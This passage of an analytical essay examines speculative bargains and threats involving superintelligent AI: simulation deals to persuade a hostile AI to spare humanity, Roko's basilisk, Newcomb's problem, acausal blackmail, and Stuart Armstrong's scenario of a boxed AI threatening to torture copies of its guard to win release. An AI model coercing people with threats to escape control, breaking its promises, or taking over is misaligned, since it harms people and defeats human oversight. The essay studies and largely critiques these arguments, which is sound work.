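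He also expects the descendants of humans to have at least as much reason to simulate this period as a hostile AI would. That seems plausible, but it is a guess about the motives of beings that may never exist, and the sign of the calculation depends on it.

Some writers try to influence the AI's guess by leaving messages for it. Matolcsi says he wrote the post mainly to give a future AI evidence that people would make the offer. Alexey Turchin describes his *Message to Any Future AI* as an "Easter egg" for an AI to find. It says that the AI is probably in a simulation testing its benevolence, with an unknown number of further simulations around it. An AI that broke out of one simulation therefore couldn't be sure it had reached the real world.

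### Would anyone keep the promise?

Matolcsi wants people to commit now because he worries they will lose interest once they are safe. A million years later, ten planets might seem like a lot to give up to help strangers in a world nobody can visit.

Another commenter answered that nothing people do today can bind their distant future selves, just as an adult would ignore a childhood promise to spend all his money on comics and toys. Matolcsi replied that he was asking for something like a hundred-millionth of the adult's money, and that many adults would keep a promise that small. The commenter wasn't persuaded, because people who wanted to create as much value as possible might find a good use for every planet.

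The promise can work even if the AI doubts it. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the simulators will keep the promise, a promise of ten planets is worth five to it, and the break-even probability rises from 9% to 17%. If it thinks the chance is 5%, the break-even probability rises to 67%.

The AI also has to keep its side of the deal. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word, since nobody could punish it for lying. Matolcsi tries to avoid this problem by having the AI rewrite its code while it still doesn't know whether anyone is watching. But the AI might fail, because reliably setting its own future goals is a version of the problem that its human makers failed to solve.

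### Soares's objections

Soares doubts there would be enough survivors to offer AIs a worthwhile trade. He thinks of reality as a set of quantum branches in which history goes differently, and suspects that our success or failure is already largely settled. A 20% estimate of humanity's chances that reflects ignorance of the facts doesn't mean that 20% of branches survive. If survival would take as much luck as winning 75 coin tosses, only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², survives. Its people couldn't buy a single star for each failed branch, even if they traded everything they owned.

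Matolcsi finds such odds implausible because chance events over a few years, such as an illness or a war, could affect whether people learn to control AI. Civilisations that diverged from ours decades ago could also reward an AI for sparing people, and more of them may have survived. Soares answers that these more distant civilisations would have many more failed worlds to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

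He also objected that survivors wouldn't know what to offer an AI, since one might want paperclips and another gold obelisks. This is a weak objection to Matolcsi's plan, because the simulators could examine the simulated AI and see what it wanted.

After Matolcsi proposed a bet, he and Soares continued the discussion in private, and Soares conceded part of the argument. He now accepts that hostile AIs should be willing to take such trades if the simulations are convincing enough, and that a meaningful share of the aliens who might offer them would do so because of an agreement like this one. This is a significant concession from the plan's most prominent critic, but it doesn't show that anyone will offer enough for an AI to spare people.

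Soares still thinks the plan amounts to hoping that aliens will buy copies of us. An AI could scan everyone's brains, kill them and sell the scans to any aliens it met. Some buyers might be kind, but he expects the result to be "weird rather than nice".

### What a convincing world would cost

Putting the AI in a test world takes little extra computing, since it is already a program, but simulating the people around it may take a lot. Simulators would therefore prefer to fill the world with behavioural models. By the rough figures given earlier, a language-model agent needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s and a detailed emulation about 6 × 10¹⁷, so emulating everyone would take about a million times as much computing as using language-model agents.

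An AI that has taken over the real world can question real people for years or examine their brains under a microscope. If such scrutiny always exposes imitations that take little compute, the AI can rule out every simulation that uses them. Only simulations whose people take more compute still match what it observes, and a given amount of compute can run fewer of those.

The bargain could still work even if simulations take a lot of resources. Suppose each simulation uses resources worth 90 planets and the AI's reward is ten planets. Only 10% of the simulators' resources then go to the AIs. If the simulators run fewer simulations and give 900 planets in each, the share rises to 91%. An AI that calculates expected gains would find the second offer more attractive, but one that considers only how likely it is to be in a simulation would find it less persuasive, because there would be only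 about a tenth as many simulations.

The power needed to simulate people depends on how much detail a convincing person requires. At the physical limit of efficiency for ordinary computers, eight billion detailed emulations would use about 140 gigawatts. That is negligible for a civilisation that controls whole stars, so ten planets would probably take up more of its resources. If the simulators had to track every molecule, at 10⁴³ FLOP/s per brain, simulating one person would take about 3 × 10²⁶ watts, most of the Sun's output.

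As a fallback in that case, Matolcsi suggests that the simulators could set aside real planets, surround them with fake stars, and let living people evolve there and build an AI. Supplying the people would then take no more than roughly one planet per test, but they would certainly be conscious, and some might suffer or die when the AI took over. He thinks simulators should create only beings who will eventually be glad to have existed, giving them an afterlife if necessary. He would therefore rather use people without experiences, or actors from outside the simulation, as long as the AI couldn't tell the difference.

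## Could a future AI have reason to punish simulated copies of people living now?

A future AI would probably gain nothing by punishing simulated copies of people who failed to help create it. By the time it could punish the copies, the original people would already have helped or not. People living now also can't predict such an AI well enough for its real intentions to affect what they do. The best-known argument to the contrary is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010.

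### Roko's argument

A user called Roko posted the argument on LessWrong in July 2010. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had proposed that a safe AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Such an AI might prevent many of the about 150,000 daily deaths, so it would have reason to bring about its own creation as soon as possible. According to Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko feared that the AI might punish people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing them.

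Applied to simulated copies, the argument needs five premises:

1. A future AI will want to have existed sooner.
2. Some people living now can foresee this AI and work out how it will reason.
3. The AI will be able to simulate those people accurately.
4. It will gain from a policy of punishing copies of those who knew about it and didn't help, because people who foresee the policy will help in order to avoid the punishment.
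5. Those people should care what happens to their copies.

If all five are true, anyone who understands the argument is in danger unless they help create the AI. The argument is named after the basilisk, a legendary creature that kills with a glance, because merely hearing it is supposed to be harmful. The AI would need copies mostly to punish people who die before it arrives, since it could punish the living directly.

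Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons this way, and he didn't want anyone to obey one. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring the developers an angry mob rather than more donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. He also suggested that worried donors could escape punishment by buying a lottery ticket after firmly resolving to donate any winnings, because on one interpretation of quantum mechanics some version of them would win.

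Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its discussion within hours, and banned the topic for about five years. He wrote at the time that a superintelligence would have a motive to carry out blackmail only if people thought about it blackmailing them in enough detail, though he doubted that anyone knew enough to do so. In 2014 he wrote that "so far as I know, Roko's Basilisk does not work", and that he had deleted the post because some unknown variant might work and spreading the idea could do no good.

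His original comment only partly fits this explanation, because he also warned in it that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more of a motive to do evil. But he said the obvious answer was to refuse such blackmail, so the comment is poor evidence that he accepted the argument.

The ban made the argument famous and led outsiders to assume that LessWrong's users believed it. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (September 2026) still called it "popular among a certain set" of futurists, effective altruists and people in the tech industry. Many of them have certainly heard of it, but Alignment Forum quotes a longtime user, Gwern, as saying that "Only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously". *Roko's basilisk*, an article on a wiki critical of LessWrong, reports that such ideas seriously distressed some people even when they were fairly sure the problem was silly.

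In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler treats the basilisk as implicit religion, meaning a commitment that takes a religious form outside any church. That may help explain why the idea holds people's attention, but it is irrelevant to whether an AI would have a motive to punish them.

### Newcomb's problem

The fourth premise depends on how a rational agent should respond when others have already predicted what it will do. Philosophers have argued about this since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969.

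Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets it out as follows. A Predictor examines you and then prepares two boxes. The transparent one contains $1,000. The opaque one contains $1 million if the Predictor expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. You then choose, and nobody can change the contents any more. If the Predictor is right with probability *R*, the average winnings are:

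one box: *R* × $1,000,000

both boxes: (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

If the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take only the opaque box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000. One-boxers do better on average whenever the accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Yet whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

Causal decision theory compares what each act would cause. Your choice can't change what is in the boxes, so the theory normally recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory compares what you should expect on learning that you had chosen each act, so it recommends taking one. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed from Yudkowsky's earlier "timeless" theory, treats your choice as the output of a procedure that the Predictor has also worked through. It recommends the output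 that would give the best results everywhere someone computes that procedure, which is also to take one box.

The last two theories differ on a variant in which both boxes are transparent and the Predictor puts in the million only for people who would leave the $1,000 behind even if they found the other box empty. Suppose you walk in and find that box empty.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | The big box is visibly empty |
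|---|---|---|
| Causal | Take both | Take the $1,000 |
| Evidential | Take one | Take the $1,000 |
| Functional, choosing a policy in advance | Take one | Leave the $1,000 |

Many philosophers think leaving the $1,000 is absurd. The argument for leaving it is that, if the Predictor is accurate, people whose policy is to leave it almost never find the box empty.

Neal defends the causal answer. He argues that people should take both boxes when they face the kind of predictor that could exist today, which relies on statistical patterns in facts such as a person's age or grades. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts. In that case you might be the simulation, and your choice would then cause the Predictor to fill the real person's box or leave it empty. If you think there is a 50% chance that you are the simulation, then on average taking one box gains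 the real person $500,000 and costs $500, so even causal decision theory recommends it.

### Why punish anyone afterwards?

The AI in Roko's argument is like the chooser in Newcomb's problem who finds the box empty. People in the past correspond to the Predictor, their help to the million dollars, and the effort the AI saves by not punishing anyone to the $1,000.

Under causal decision theory, the AI shouldn't punish anyone, because punishment uses resources and can't increase the help it received in the past. Evidential decision theory normally leads to the same conclusion. The AI already knows when it was created and who helped, so punishing someone would give it no further evidence that it was created earlier or that more people helped.

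An agent that chooses actions for their effects can have a reason to punish past acts if this deters future ones, which is one reason courts punish people. But once the AI exists, nobody can help to create it sooner, so the punishment would have no one to deter. Its builders could program it in advance to punish people who hadn't donated. The threat would then come from the builders, who might profit from it. Yudkowsky has said that if he expected a design to torture people for not helping, he would build a different AI.

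It isn't enough for the AI to have wished that it had such a policy. The philosopher Gregory Kavka illustrated the difficulty in 1983 with a billionaire who offers you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a mildly poisonous liquid the next afternoon. If you do intend to, you get the money in the morning, whether or not you later drink. Since you will then have no reason to drink, it's hard to see how you could intend to at midnight. The AI's position is worse because it didn't exist when its intention was supposed to influence people.

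### Acausal reasoning

Functional decision theory could in principle recommend punishment, because it evaluates policies by everything that depends on them, including other people's predictions. Similar reasoning makes cooperation possible between agents that have no contact. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes the idea that cooperating with a sufficiently similar opponent makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too.

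Suppose two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *r*, cooperating gives you an average of 10*r* dollars, and defecting gives you *r* + 15(1 − *r*). Cooperating is better if *r* is above 62.5%. This calculation treats the correlation between the choices as a reason to cooperate, which causal decision theory doesn't.

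According to the Alignment Forum, Roko turned this into blackmail. In the example, Alice lives now and knows the exact program of Bob, an AI that will exist later. If she can see that Bob will punish her unless she leaves him money, she has an ordinary reason to pay. Because she bases her prediction on Bob's program, his decision to punish affects what she does, even though he makes it later.

People don't have Bob's program. Consider three people who have heard of the basilisk. Anna is frightened and helps whether or not the AI would really punish her. Ben ignores the story either way. A policy of punishment changes neither person's behavior, so neither gives the AI a reason to adopt it. Carla can work out what the AI would actually do and helps only if it would punish her, so only she makes the policy worthwhile.

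Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, had the knowledge needed to be in Carla's position, even if they tried. This seems right. In Newcomb's problem, a powerful Predictor studies an ordinary person, but Roko's argument requires an ordinary person to predict an AI far more capable than any human, built to a design that doesn't exist yet. At best, people can guess from general considerations, much like the statistical predictors in Neal's realistic cases, where he recommends taking both boxes.

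An extremely powerful AI might find the threat of punishment worthwhile even if it persuaded very few people to help. On ordinary computers at the physical limit of energy efficiency, a detailed emulation would run on about 17 watts. Punishing one copy for a year would then take about 150 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an efficient refrigerator uses in that time. If the AI valued one extra helper a million times as much as that electricity, the gain would outweigh the energy used even if the threat produced only two helpers for every million people punished.

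The policy could also drive away potential helpers, because someone who foresees that an AI will torture people has a good reason to stop anyone from building it. Roko himself reacted this way. So even if people could predict the AI slightly better than chance, it's unclear whether its policy would speed up or delay its arrival.

### Refusing to pay

A person who can predict the AI can still refuse to give in. In 2010 Yudkowsky proposed that agents "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". If a blackmailer can foresee the refusal, it gains nothing by making the threat.

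*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which a researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's program. The researcher can release a virus that will do $150 million of damage to the researcher and the same to the system unless the system pays $100 million. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| The system's policy | Researcher releases the virus | Researcher does nothing |
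|---|---|---|
| Pay | System −100, researcher +100 | 0 for both |
| Refuse | System −150, researcher −150 | 0 for both |

Once the virus is out, paying saves the system $50 million. But a researcher who can read the program will release the virus only if the system would pay. A system that would pay therefore loses $100 million, while one that would refuse loses nothing.

The researcher may be unsure whether the system will pay. If *r* is the probability that it will, the threat is profitable when 100*r* exceeds 150(1 − *r*), so *r* must be above 60%. The system can't be sure that refusing will protect it, because some researchers may misread the program or release the virus out of spite. Refusing is still the better policy if every researcher would threaten a system that pays and fewer than two thirds would threaten one that refuses.

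The system in this example can rewrite itself after the researcher has stolen the program. A purely causal reasoner sees no point in rewriting itself to refuse, since that won't change the stolen copy. A functional reasoner expects the copy to reach the same conclusion it does, so it decides to refuse, and the copy does too. So the kind of reasoning that seems to make people vulnerable to the basilisk also provides a defence.

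The defence is weaker when threats are cheap to carry out. If carrying out the threat cost the researcher $1 instead of $150 million, a chance of payment just above one in 100 million would make it profitable. The researcher would still have no reason to threaten someone who was certain to refuse, but an AI that couldn't tell who would refuse might threaten everyone.

### Problems with refusal

Nobody has proved that refusing every threat is the best policy. According to the Alignment Forum, an equilibrium without blackmail still has no formal definition, and the theory that recommends the best overall policy isn't fully formalised. Nobody has shown that an agent following one of these theories would give in to blackmail, either.

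A threat can also be hard to tell from an offer. Suppose an AI can bring the dead back as emulations and does so only for people who helped to create it. The same policy offers the helpers a reward if the AI would otherwise have left everyone dead, but penalises the rest if it would otherwise have brought everyone back.

One possible test for whether an AI is making a threat is whether it would treat you better if it had no hope of influencing you. People would need to know a great deal about the AI to apply this test, and reasonable people could still disagree about what it would otherwise have done. The same problem affects bargains with an AI over sparing people, where what one side sees as a lost reward may look like a punishment to the other.

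Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, describes a further problem he calls commitment races. If one agent has already committed to a threat, the other may do best to give in. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit first, perhaps before it has thought carefully or learned much about the other. If both commit early, one may have to carry out a terrible threat against another that has committed to refusing, leaving both worse off.

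Yudkowsky replies that such commitments work only against agents that respond foolishly to them. He imagines that he and another person must agree on how to split $10 or both get nothing. If the other person demands $6, he will agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. At 83%, the other person gets $4.98 on average, less than the $5 they would get by asking for half, so committing early to the larger demand doesn't help them.

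This answer would leave Yudkowsky himself with an average of only $3.32 instead of $5. It also assumes that the two agree on what is fair. If the other person sincerely believes that $6 is fair, the rule still causes about one deal in six to fail. Yudkowsky expects some version of his reasoning to cover every case, but he hasn't shown that it does.

Commitment races are a serious problem for AI systems that can inspect each other's programs, but they support the basilisk argument much less. A commitment influences only those who can detect it, and people today can't observe what a future AI has committed itself to, even though the AI can look up whether they gave in.

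### AIs with opposite demands

Even someone willing to give in would have to know what the AI wanted. A different AI might punish people for speeding up the development of dangerous technology, or for helping to create a rival with other goals. At least one person who took such threats seriously came to fear that hostile AIs would torture them for trying to save the world.

If the punishments for helping and for not helping are equally severe, helping makes a person safer only if punishment for not helping is more likely. The same reasoning applies to simulators who might reward opposite behaviour.

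There is no reason to expect the two threats to cancel exactly. If the punishment is bad enough, even a tiny difference in probability could outweigh everything else in a person's life. Roko later put the chance of harm at around 1 in 500, which would matter a great deal if it were well founded. But these probabilities are guesses about the motives of unknown AIs, and nobody can estimate the difference between them. A slightly different guess would change the conclusion from giving away all one's money to doing the opposite, so this reasoning is a poor guide to action.

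Yudkowsky suggested in 2010 that a friendly AI could also cancel out whatever people had done in response to genuine blackmail, so that blackmailers would gain nothing. If people expected this, threats would be even less likely to work.

### Does a copy's fate concern the original?

An AI that had never scanned someone's brain would have to reconstruct the person from records, which don't contain enough information to identify one particular mind. The critical wiki's *Roko's basilisk* makes the same objection and adds that recovering the lost data would require reversing entropy. This objection applies to most of the dead, but not to people who are still alive when the AI arrives or whose brains were preserved well enough to scan.

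The AI wouldn't need an accurate copy to decide whom to punish, because donation records could show who had helped. Accuracy matters to the person copied, who has less reason to identify with a copy that shares their name but has the wrong memories.

In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky considers a conscious program that someone stops, copies and restarts in two places. If one version will see red and the other green, it seems the program should expect a 50% chance of seeing each colour. On this view, if an AI will one day make a perfect copy of a person's present state, that person should expect, to some degree, to wake up as the copy.

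If a person should consider themselves equally likely to be the original or any of their copies, then an AI that makes 1,000 copies of their mind as it is tonight, and punishes them all, gives them a 99.9% chance of waking up to punishment. The AI could therefore change what the person should expect tomorrow morning by choosing how many copies to make a century later. That is strange enough to cast doubt on using the rule this way, though it doesn't show which rule is right.

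On another view, the copy is a new person who remembers the original's life, and nothing that happens to the copy affects the original. According to the critical wiki, this makes the threat meaningless to the original, so the AI has no incentive to carry it out.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies AI agents that can first watch a simulation of themselves playing the same game. The simulated agents can do the same, and so on, until a simulation fails to run. If simulations fail 10% of the time, there are ten levels on average and only one is real, so each agent has to take seriously the possibility that it is simulated. The paper assumes that these agents care only about results in the real world, so threatening to hurt their copies would have no effect on them unless it changed something outside the simulation.

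In his earlier *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, on the assumption that the simulated chooser has sympathy for the real one or that both want the money to go to charity. It doesn't follow that the real person should make sacrifices to protect the simulation.

Another version of the threat, like the one against Dr. Evil, avoids the question of identity by suggesting that you might already be the copy. In February 2010, before Roko's post, Stuart Armstrong described an AI locked in a computer that threatens to create and torture many copies of its guard, all facing the same decision, unless he lets it out. With 1,000 copies, the guard might put the chance that he is the real one at one in 1,001.

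Here the AI at least has something to gain, because the real guard can still release it. But it would need a scan of his brain and enough hardware to run the copies, and the real guard could switch it off. The AI in Roko's argument already exists and is free, so it gains nothing if a copy reliving 2026 decides to help it.

A person can also care about a copy without identifying with it, just as people care about strangers. The wiki's conclusion is therefore hasty, because a threat to torture someone else can still be effective. But then the copy's resemblance to the original hardly matters, since the AI could threaten to torture any conscious being. Someone who cared about the victims would have a strong reason to stop anyone from building such an AI.
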